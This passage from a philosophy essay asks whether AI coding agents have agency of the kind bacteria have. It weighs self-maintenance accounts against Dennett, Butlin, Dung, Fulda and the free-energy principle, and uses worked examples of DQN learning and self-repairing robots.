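One coding agent is not enough to rule out other sources of norms. Agents that seem to have goals of their own would provide better evidence. Researchers could restore the deleted instructions in half of the OpenLife agents and leave their memories untouched. If those agents immediately went back to waiting for messages, their independence would have come from the description in the prompt. If they kept pursuing their earlier projects despite the instructions, something in their history would be sustaining those projects, and anyone arguing for "no" would have to explain what it was.

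### Autonomy on loan from people

On a second view, the coding agent has no norms of its own but helps to maintain something that does. The agent helps to maintain the company, which needs correct bills to keep its customers. The company maintains the agent with the money those customers pay, and other parts of the company contribute in other ways. If the company is a self-maintaining system, the agent meets Mossio and colleagues' conditions for having a function in it, much as a heart has a function in an animal, which needs it to act, without being an agent itself.

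This view explains well why a failed repair would have mattered. The failure would have harmed the company, so the agent would have malfunctioned even though nothing in it had broken down. The view also keeps responsibility with people, where most of us would place it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that treating lethal autonomous weapons as agents hides the people who authorize them and answer for what they do. It also describes groups of AI agents that divide up work and negotiate with each other as coordinating under protocols that people designed.

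The main difficulty is whether a company maintains itself in the right sense. Montévil and Mossio doubted that even a band of hunters and cooks formed a closed system, whereas Barandiaran includes governments among the things that really have the powers of agents. If companies do not qualify, a defender of the view can appeal instead to the individual engineer, whose agency the coding agent extends while she sleeps.

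A forgotten agent is also awkward for this view. Suppose the company abandons its billing program but nobody switches off the timer, so the agent still runs every night and repairs code that no one will use. The loop works as it did before, yet on this view the agent lost its function when people stopped needing the repairs. A defender can accept this, because a heart kept beating in a laboratory dish has also lost its function.

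The view would gain support if companies came to depend on AI agents for the companies' own upkeep and restored the agents after failures, as a body replaces damaged tissue. It would lose support if an agent kept up a pattern of activity that served neither its company nor anyone else, and the cause was more than a timer someone had forgotten to turn off.

### Whether a loop could sustain itself

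Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency does not require a metabolism, and Barandiaran and Almendros repeat that a network of habits could also form an individual. They expect that different architectures could bring machines closer to living action. So if the activity of an AI agent's loop sustained the pattern that produced that activity, the pattern could be an individual in much the same way as a habit.

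The billing agent cannot meet this condition as long as its run ends with the repair. An agent that looks after the same program for years could come closer. Suppose it keeps a note to write a test before each change. The note leads it to write tests, the tests catch mistakes, and the agent keeps the note because it helped. If the agent also deletes any note it has not used for a month, this one will last only as long as the agent acts on it. The note and the practice of writing tests would then maintain each other.

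The OpenLife agents have something like this. Their files shape their actions, which lead them to rewrite the files, while other processes strengthen or remove stored memories. Over the first weeks, the agents' independent writing also became easier to tell apart, though they remained almost indistinguishable in conversation. Masumori and colleagues take the growing differences in writing as a sign that the agents were becoming individuals, but add that their measure reflects what the agents wrote about, not a stable personality. Diaries on different subjects would also be easy to tell apart, so the result shows that the agents' histories diverged, but not whether any of them was maintaining itself.

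The fact that the researchers paid the allowance is not decisive, because a dairy cow also depends on a farmer for her feed. The more important difference from the cow is that the OpenLife agents maintain their files and build some of their missing tools but leave the models, accounts and computers to others. Earning the money would not be enough by itself either, since a vending machine can take in more than it costs to run without having any norms. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), which considers the three conditions for an agent on a public blockchain, treats economic viability only as a precondition for normativity.

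If people wrote the deletion rule, then they put the note at risk, as with the simulated habits. This objection is not fatal if what sustains a norm matters more than where it came from. It is harder to meet the requirement that the agent respond to threats to its own pattern. An agent that deletes every unused note, including those its other practices depend on, would have habits but would not regulate them.

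Researchers could test for such regulation by removing a note that an agent relies on and observing whether its other activities lead it to write the note again without help. They could also move the files to a different model. If the practice continued, it would belong to the loop and not just to the first model's training. But if the original model developed the same practice every time it started with empty files, the practice would probably come from its training. The most informative test would give the agent a task that it could finish faster by abandoning the practice. If the agent protected the practice only when doing so helped with the task, it would still be regulating itself by the task's standard. If it protected the practice even when this hindered the task, and did so because losing the practice would disrupt its other activities, it would have a norm that nobody had assigned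 to it.

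## The objection that the criteria favour living things

A critic can object that testing for activities that sustain one another biases the whole inquiry towards living things, because biologists first described such activities in cells. Barandiaran and colleagues took their three conditions from the ordinary use of words such as "action", but they reached their full definition by examining the simplest living systems and leaving out the chemical details. Four of the five cases in their table are living things, and the fifth is a gas. If theorists generalize from cells, it is no surprise that computers do not fit the resulting definition.

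Any theory of agency has to start from some examples, though, and the choice affects the verdicts. Philosophers have usually started from people who act on their intentions, and Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that this makes simpler kinds of agency difficult to account for. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, whose test a bacterium would probably fail, started from humans and higher animals, such as a cat that pushes mugs off tables. Starting from cells is therefore not a mistake in itself. The critic has to say what went wrong afterwards, and could mean any of three things:

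- The definition names life outright.
- The definition does not name life, but in fact only living things meet its conditions.
- The definition mistakes how agency arose for what agency is.

Some definitions do restrict agency to living things. In *Biological Theory*, Mossio describes agency as a capacity of "autonomous living beings (roughly speaking: organisms)". This is reasonable in a theory of biological agency, but anyone who used it to prove that machines cannot be agents would be assuming the conclusion. The 2009 definition avoids this because a self-sustaining network can meet it without having a metabolism.

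A condition is not biased just because only living things meet it. In 1900 only people could play a full game of chess, but the rules did not favour people, and people later built machines that could play.

A more serious charge is that the criteria define agency by its origin in living things rather than by its nature. Someone who had seen only birds might define flying as staying in the air by flapping wings, and would then have to deny that aeroplanes fly. We can easily see that mistake because we know what flying is without reference to birds. People don't agree in the same way about what agency is, so the critic needs to provide an account of it that doesn't rely on self-maintenance.

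### Agency without self-maintenance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the most permissive account. One can predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits or its design, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has goals if attributing them helps to predict what it will do, and there is no deeper fact about whether the goals are real. The engineer with the billing program can predict that her coding agent will run the tests again after a change by assuming that it wants them to pass, though she could not work this out from the model's parameters. A bacterium also has goals on this view, because it reliably avoids harmful chemicals.

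A rock does not qualify, because we can predict its roll down a hill from gravity just as well without saying that it wants to reach the bottom. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, follows Dennett's later view that the patterns in behaviour are objective, even though we need the intentional stance to pick them out. On this view, the usefulness of the stance does not simply depend on who is predicting. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that behaviour alone is much weaker evidence of agency than a study of the mechanism that produces it.

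In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin looks at the mechanism that produces a system's outputs. He holds that an agent has learned to produce some of its outputs because of what they make possible later. He compares two programs. AlexNet learned to label pictures by receiving the correct label after each attempt, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN learned to play Atari games from changes in the score, and each of its actions affected its next input.

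DQN estimates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action it adjusts the estimate to reduce this error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action with the highest estimate there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that in a game, taking a coin scores 1 point and ends the game, while opening a door scores nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment removes half the error.

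| | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for taking the treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first game | 0 | 0 |
| After one game with the treasure | 0 | 5 |
| After two games with the treasure | 2.25 | 7.5 |

In the second game, the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the door's estimated value rises to 2.25. The coin can never be worth more than 1, so the program now selects the door, even though the door itself scores nothing. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and considers DQN an agent, but not AlexNet.

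Butlin's test depends on how the system came to behave as it does. A program shaped by this sort of learning is still an agent after its parameters stop changing, but a program that learned only to imitate DQN's moves is not, even if it plays identically. In 2022 Butlin also excluded language models that had only learned to predict the next word, because their outputs in training did not affect their later inputs. This reason would not apply to a coding agent whose model was trained with rewards for complete repairs, since opening one file affects what the model reads next. Such an agent would probably pass his test, even while it was not learning. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin 2023) argues further that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons.

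*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that every agent must have a similar ability, namely to model what its possible actions would lead to. *E. coli* apparently lacks it, since its brief memory covers only the past.

Dung thinks that no single test is enough, and rates systems on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek out certain states and return to them after disturbances.
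- Autonomy, in Dung's sense, is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons and to reflect on them.

On Dung's account, a system with no goal-directedness is not an agent. Two goal-directed systems may differ on his dimensions of agency without either being more of an agent overall. For example, a bacterium acts without a prompt, but the billing agent plans much further ahead. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has little efficacy but may score highly on every other dimension. Dung's "autonomy" is closer to engineering autonomy than to constitutive or interactive autonomy, and none of his dimensions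 involves self-maintenance.

He argues that an account of agency should not rule out artificial agents in advance, because it would then have to deny agency to a machine that behaved and functioned exactly like a person. He also assumes that artificial agents are conceptually possible, reasoning that an account that excluded them could not describe how they differ from one another. This is a good reason to want a vocabulary for comparing AI systems, but it is not evidence that those systems are agents. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes they are. Using machines as the main examples can bias an account of agency as easily as using cells can.

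| Account | What an agent needs | Bacterium | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | behaviour that is easier to predict by attributing goals | yes | yes |
| Butlin | learning that is sensitive to what its outputs make possible | doubtful, unless natural selection can replace learning | probably |
| *Agency as a functional kind* | a model of what its possible actions would lead to | apparently not | probably |
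| Dung | some goal-directedness, with further abilities in degrees | yes | yes |
| van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | actions that depend on its individual history | no | partly, if it keeps its notes |
| Barandiaran and colleagues | a self-sustaining network that regulates its exchanges by its own norms | yes | no |

### Groups, and people with machines

The 2009 definition may be less strict than the table suggests. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that it admits some systems that are not alive as wholes. She starts from the 1998 proposal by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a person and a device can form a single cognitive system. As she presents it, this happens when processes in the body and in the device continuously affect each other. For example, a blind woman might cross a room with a device that turns camera images into patterns of touch. As she moves,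 the images change, and the resulting patterns affect how she moves next. Tomczyk holds that the woman and the device together form an individual that starts its own activity and pursues its own goal. The woman supplies the intention and motivation, but Tomczyk thinks it does not matter which part of the system meets the conditions.

This makes the conditions easy to meet. A cyclist and her bicycle affect each other continuously, so together they would also be an agent, but that wouldn't show whether a bicycle is an agent by itself. Fred Cummins makes a similar argument about the kitten whose mother pulls it close to warm it. If an observer treats the whole family as one system, the movement comes from inside it, and the family meets all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts that an agent's boundaries depend partly on what the observer wants to study.

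Groups are a harder case because it is not obvious that people combine into a larger individual. John Mingers objects that a group does not produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had avoided this problem by treating communications, not people, as the parts of a social system. A communication occurs when someone expresses information and someone else understands it. Each communication leads to others, as when a proposal at a committee meeting prompts an objection, which prompts an amendment. Mingers replies that Luhmann does not explain how communications arise from the people who take part.

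Tomczyk also discusses Dave Elder-Vass's example of a queue, in which the group puts pressure on each person to wait her turn, a power that no member has alone. Tomczyk admits it is difficult to attribute a goal to a queue, but she thinks that groups people form for a purpose can be agents with norms of their own.

If she is right, a whole can meet the 2009 definition without being alive. But she acknowledges that its living parts enable it to meet the conditions, so her cases don't show that a machine could do so on its own. Luhmann's idea would come closer to showing this, because if communications can form a self-sustaining system, messages between AI agents might form one too, unless understanding a message requires a mind.

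### A boundary drawn by statistics

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle admits far more systems than Tomczyk does. It treats survival as the avoidance of improbable states. The surprisal of a state is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding the system in that state, and free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. If a person's temperature is near 37 °C 90 per cent of the time, that state has a surprisal of about 0.1, while a temperature that occurs 0.1 per cent of the time has a surprisal of about 6.9. Shivering and sweating keep the body in states of low surprisal.

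The principle can also draw a boundary without asking what produced it. A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside statistically:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the inside by studying the outside. For a thermostat, the blanket might consist of the temperature at its sensor and the position of its switch, neither of which the thermostat has to make or repair.

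Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, objects that pendulums and people both have this kind of stability. A pendulum slowed by friction spends most of its time hanging straight down and returns there after a push. Nave argues that the principle's defenders must either treat talk of goals as a convenient way of speaking or attribute goals to almost everything.

They could exclude the pendulum by requiring a system to forecast the results of its actions. But Nave also describes the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and adjusts the supply to hold the grid at 400 kilovolts. The centre runs on the electricity it manages, so it would stop if it failed for long enough. But its wires and transistors would survive the blackout, unlike the parts of a starved cell. Nave therefore prefers closure of constraints as an account of agency.

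The control centre in her example does differ from a cell, but this does not show that agency depends on the difference. Someone who thinks that forecasting and control are enough for agency will accept that the control centre is an agent.

### Whose action and whose goal

A looser account still needs a way to identify which system is acting and what its goal is. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that both always depend on the choice of reference frame. For example, the boundary of a learning program could be drawn around its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Whether the program adapts also depends on the standard used. If it always responds to the same input in the same way, one observer may say that it adapts to its surroundings, while another may say that it never changes.

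Behaviour alone also cannot determine which goal a system has. A broken thermostat that always outputs 20 °C could be pursuing the goal of outputting 20 °C. A reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no action could have earned more. Every theory therefore needs some further principle. Dennett uses predictive value, Butlin uses the history of learning, and Barandiaran and colleagues use the conditions under which the system would cease to exist.

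Abel and colleagues would call this last choice arbitrary too, but that seems too strong. People choose which question to ask about a bacterium, but the answer depends on how the bacterium is organized. For example, an observer may draw a boundary through the middle of it, but neither half will maintain itself.

Butlin can also say that DQN's moves belong to DQN, because its own learning produced them, and that its goal is the reward it learned to obtain. Barandiaran and colleagues would object that the goal is the programmers', because the programmers decided that points should count. But an accountant who keeps her employer's books is acting, even though her employer set the goal. If her work counts as action because she has adopted that goal, then Barandiaran and colleagues have to show that only a self-sustaining individual can adopt a goal. Their argument that a norm must belong to an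 individual does not show this, because Butlin could say that DQN is enough of an individual.

The objection that the definition refers to life therefore holds against wording like Mossio's, if anyone uses it to exclude machines, but not against the 2009 definition. Only living things, or groups with living members, seem to meet the 2009 definition at present, but that is not a flaw in it. It would become a flaw if defenders added a new condition whenever a machine came close to qualifying. Nave already finds the enactivist definition of autonomy too loose, and her stricter version would make it harder for anything without a metabolism to qualify.

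The charge of confusing origin with nature still applies in a weaker form, because Barandiaran and colleagues require even a non-living agent's organization to be "isomorphic or analogous" to metabolism. Cells are good evidence that self-maintenance can give a system norms, but they cannot show that nothing else can. The rival accounts, however, do not show that rewards or predictive success make a norm the system's own. The 2009 definition therefore supports the claim that present AI agents lack the kind of agency that bacteria have, but not that they lack every kind.

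## The objection that self-maintenance does not explain behaviour

Even if bacteria and AI agents differ in kind, the difference may not help anyone predict what either will do. The engineer with the billing program can often predict her coding agent's next step without knowing who pays for its electricity. A biologist who knows how the receptors and motors of *E. coli* work can predict which way the cells will drift in a gradient of aspartate, and the prediction does not depend on the fact that the cells build their own receptors. The objection is therefore that once we know how a system is controlled and what its goal is, we learn nothing more about its behaviour from the fact that it also maintains itself.

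In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue more broadly that agency explains nothing in biology that mechanisms and natural selection do not. When a wound heals, for example, biologists can trace the signals that stop the bleeding and make cells divide, and natural selection explains why those signals work so well. Adding that the organism aims to heal gives an experimenter nothing to alter or measure. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (2026) that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all of biology risks attributing a hidden self-awareness to every living thing. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, Ball replies that their target is too broad, but agrees that anyone who thinks mechanisms and selection cannot explain agency needs strong evidence.

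The theory of autonomy mostly escapes this criticism because it does not offer agency as an alternative to mechanism. DiFrisco and Gawne acknowledge that Moreno and Mossio define agency in terms of processes that biologists can explain without mentioning agency. But the objection that self-maintenance does not explain behaviour remains, since closure of constraints could be real without helping to explain why a cell swims left.

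### Why biologists speak of agents

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two reasons for calling organisms agents. One is to set them apart from other things, including biological things such as organs and species. The other is to make sense of evolved behaviour. A biologist might say that a rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it will not survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. The rat may not know this, but describing her this way helps the biologist work out why natural selection favoured the behaviour.

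Okasha also separates four meanings of "agent":

- A minimal agent does something, as when a rat moves its own paw instead of having a scientist move it.
- An intelligent agent, in the sense used in artificial intelligence, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
- A rational agent, in the sense used in economics, chooses consistently enough that it seems to be maximizing something.
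- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

The description of the rat treats her as if she were an intentional agent. Okasha thinks the concept of an intelligent agent comes closest to saying what sets organisms apart, but the immune system and many single cells in the body are also agents in that sense. He concludes that none of the four meanings of "agent" captures autonomy.

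His analysis suggests that the objection partly faults the theory of autonomy for failing to do something it was not designed to do. The theory is mainly about what sets organisms apart, and it could succeed at that without predicting much behaviour, just as a definition of "mammal" can be correct without predicting where a whale will swim. But its defenders also claim that self-maintenance is the source of an organism's goals, and goals are supposed to help explain what organisms do.

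### Fulda's two demands

Fulda argues in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that a scientific account of agency must meet two demands. The first, causal location, is to specify the physical conditions that produce agency, and to do so without words such as "agent" or "goal". The second, explanatory indispensability, is to show that an agent's goals explain something that its mechanisms alone do not.

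He thinks that Moreno and Mossio's account, which he calls constitutive, meets only the demand for causal location, because it identifies agency with part of a closure of constraints. A rival account, which he calls dynamical and associates with the philosopher Denis Walsh, meets only the demand for explanatory indispensability. It defines a goal as a state that a system tends to reach under many different conditions by adjusting its behaviour. For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle would have turned left if the gazelle had jumped left, and right if it had jumped right. The goal of catching the gazelle explains this whole pattern, while the sequence of muscle contractions explains only the path the cheetah took. But the dynamical account leaves out the mechanisms inside the cheetah.

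Fulda objects that the constitutive account recognizes too few goals. An animal may try to catch an insect or cool down slightly, and it will not die if it fails. He argues that the account cannot count these as goals because it defines failure as ceasing to exist. This objection seems too strong, since Mossio and colleagues already accept that a trait can have a function without being essential to survival. A norm can also apply to a kind of activity, not just to a single attempt, and an insect-eater that never catches an insect will starve.

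Fulda also objects that the account misunderstands what it means to do something in order to reach a goal. Saying that swimming helps to maintain a bacterium describes an effect of what it did, while saying that it swam in order to get glucose also implies something about what it would have done in different circumstances. According to Fulda, if one pathway had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire.

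This is a fair description of a cheetah, but bacteria fit it only partly. Krembel and colleagues' mutants without methylation sites did not find another way to climb the gradient, though some cells that have lost most of the signalling machinery are still capable of a little chemotaxis. Biologists therefore have to study the mechanism to find out what alternatives a cell has, because they cannot infer them from the goal of getting glucose.

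Fulda's own solution combines the two accounts in two stages. The dynamical account would first define agency as a pattern of behaviour that different kinds of system can share. Closure of constraints would then explain how organisms produce that pattern, but would no longer be part of what agency is. Fulda compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk have different molecules, but physicists can describe how all three flow without mentioning the molecules.

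A guided missile is a problem for this proposal because it also turns left when its target does. Fulda does not count the missile as an agent, since its goal comes from its designers while an organism's goals are intrinsic. But we cannot tell where the missile's goal came from by observing how it pursues its target. If closure determines whether a goal is intrinsic, then closure helps to define agency after all, and if nothing does, the missile seems to qualify as an agent. Fulda therefore needs something like self-maintenance to distinguish organisms from missiles, although self-maintenance would not help anyone predict where the missile will go.

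Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate the question of which systems might have goals from the question of whether it is helpful to explain something by a goal. They use self-maintenance to answer only the first, by asking whether a thing could maintain itself and reproduce if someone moved it to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms could, which makes them candidates for having goals. A heart moved to a random place in the body would fail, yet it is still useful to say that the heart is for pumping blood.

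### Actions that do not maintain the actor

The objection so far has been that self-maintenance adds nothing to a correct prediction. Sometimes it even seems to suggest the wrong one. Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically during the breeding season that they suffer anaemia, internal bleeding and liver damage, and die soon afterwards. Males that researchers keep from mating live longer. A theory that animals act to maintain themselves would lead us to expect more restraint.

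Defenders can reply that such behaviour maintains something other than the actor's body, but each version of this reply has a cost:

| Behaviour | What it might maintain | Cost of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| A male antechinus mates and dies | the line of parents and offspring | the norm no longer comes from the animal's own upkeep |
| A honeybee stings a mammal and dies | the colony | the bee acts by the colony's norm, much as an organ serves a body |
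| A kitten chases a piece of string | skills that it will need for hunting | somebody has to show that the play improves those skills |
| A smoker lights another cigarette | the habit of smoking | the habit and the body have conflicting norms |

The reply about the colony has independent support. Beekeepers routinely move whole hives, and the colonies continue to grow and reproduce, so they pass Bourrat and Barron's test. It is harder to find a larger system that a person maintains by jumping into a river to save a stranger's child. A defender could say that the rescue maintains her commitments and sense of who she is. But if self-maintenance includes acting on whatever one cares about, it no longer explains why people care about some things and not others.

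Adding more levels also makes the theory harder to test. An antechinus that mates itself to death can be described as maintaining its line, and one that holds back as maintaining its body, so the theory does not predict which will happen. Natural selection gives a better prediction. If males that mate frantically leave more offspring than males that hold back, the behaviour will tend to spread despite the damage to their livers.

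To avoid this problem, a defender has to identify the self-maintaining system before explaining the behaviour. For example, if a smoker's urge weakens after several months without cigarettes, that is some evidence that smoking maintains the habit. But it does not tell us whether she will smoke tonight, when a cigarette would help maintain the habit but harm her lungs. To predict that, we need to know how strong the urge is and what else influences her choice.

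A simpler reply is to accept that an agent can do things that maintain nothing. The theory would then require only that agents maintain themselves and regulate some of their exchanges to that end. This fits all four cases reasonably well, but self-maintenance would then identify the agent without explaining everything it does.

### Goals, damage and a blocked metabolism

Self-maintenance more plausibly explains why a system has certain goals at all. Natural selection explains how *E. coli* came to have a receptor for aspartate. But selection could favour the receptor only because detecting aspartate helped the cells in some way, most obviously by leading them to food, and what counts as food for them depends on their metabolism.

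An organism's needs do not always explain its behaviour. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shiny surface for water. Past selection and the insects' senses explain why they choose the bonnet, while the eggs' needs explain only why it is a bad place to lay them.

Researchers could help to separate control from upkeep by altering metabolism while leaving the control pathway intact. For example, they could block an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to get energy from its food, without altering the receptors, CheA or CheY. If the cells' steering changed within seconds, metabolism would probably be sending a signal to the pathway, as in the bacteria that Egbert and colleagues simulated. But that signal would be part of the cell's control system, just as a battery reading is part of a robot's.

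The self-maintenance account also predicts a slower effect. A cell that steered only by its receptors would at first climb the gradient as before. As its energy ran out, its motors would slow down and it would stop being able to replace worn-out proteins, so it would get worse at swimming toward food even though the researcher had not touched the machinery for swimming. The cell would recover only if the enzyme were restored before the damage became too great.

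A complete description of the cell's mechanisms already includes how it powers its motors and makes its receptors, as a critic could point out, but this weakens the objection that self-maintenance does not explain behaviour. We cannot infer from the pathway between receptor and motor alone how long that pathway will last, and if "the control mechanism" also includes everything that keeps the pathway working, then self-maintenance is already part of the explanation.

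### A matched comparison

The clearest test would compare two systems with the same controller, where only one system depends on the controller's success. Suppose two robots seek light using identical programs, motors and arrays of small sensors. Each day 10 per cent of the sensors wear out, and a robot with fewer working sensors is worse at finding light. One robot collects energy from the light and uses it to make new sensors. A technician gives the other robot new sensors regardless of what it does. Both robots get their power for driving from outside, so they differ only in how their sensors are replaced.

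Let *x* be the share of a robot's sensors that work and *L* the brightness of the room, from 0 to 1. With time in days, a simple model of the two robots is:

self-repairing: dx/dt = 0.5Lx(1 − x) − 0.1x

supplied: dx/dt = 0.4(1 − x) − 0.1x

In each equation, the first term is the rate of repair and the last is the rate of wear. Only the self-repairing robot's repairs depend on the light and on how many of its sensors already work. The numbers are chosen so that in full light both robots settle with 80 per cent of their sensors working.

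| Change | Self-repairing robot | Supplied robot |
|---|---|---|
| None, in full light | 80% of sensors work | 80% |
| The light falls to half | settles at 60% | stays at 80% |
| The light falls to a tenth | drops to about 11% after 30 days, and eventually to zero | stays at 80% |
| An accident leaves 20% working, in full light | at first regains about 6 percentage points a day | at first regains about 30 points a day |
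| Someone rewrites the program so that the robot seeks darkness | gradually loses all its sensors | stays at 80% and goes on seeking darkness |

Two robots with the same working sensors in the same place would make the same next move, so the objection is correct over short periods. Over days, their behaviour would diverge. In dim light, the self-repairing robot would steer worse and worse, while the supplied robot would steer as well as its sensors and the light allowed.

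The last row also helps explain why systems have the goals they do. If someone built a thousand self-repairing robots with random programs and came back a year later, most of those still working would have programs that led them to light. Every program would have survived among the supplied robots. Self-maintenance can therefore explain which goals last, even where it does not explain how a system pursues them.

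These predictions require only that the robot's upkeep depend on its success, not that the robot make its own sensors. A technician who supplied sensors in proportion to the light the robot found would produce the same results. An outside party can therefore create this dependence, as a company does when it withdraws AI models that fail. The comparison shows that the dependence can explain behaviour, but not that the resulting norms belong to the robot.

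In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami worry that if a system's organization is enough to produce its behaviour, its ends as such make no difference to that behaviour. Their Participation Criterion requires that measurement could in principle distinguish behaviour that has an end from behaviour that has none, and that the difference not rest on physical factors that already explain it. The two robots fail this test because the difference in their repairs explains everything in the table.

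Froese and colleagues suggest that ends might instead appear as extra unpredictability in the processes underlying an action, though they acknowledge that this is speculative. Such unpredictability would be hard to interpret, because an unmeasured mechanism could also cause it. Their standard also seems too demanding. The shape of an arch helps explain why a bridge stands, even though the shape is not an additional force on the stones. Self-maintenance can explain behaviour in a similar way, as a fact about how a system's mechanisms depend on one another.

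The claim about norms is different because it adds no prediction to the equations. Saying that darkness is bad for the self-repairing robot classifies the loss of sensors as a failure by the robot's own standard. Whether that classification is right depends on the arguments about where norms come from.
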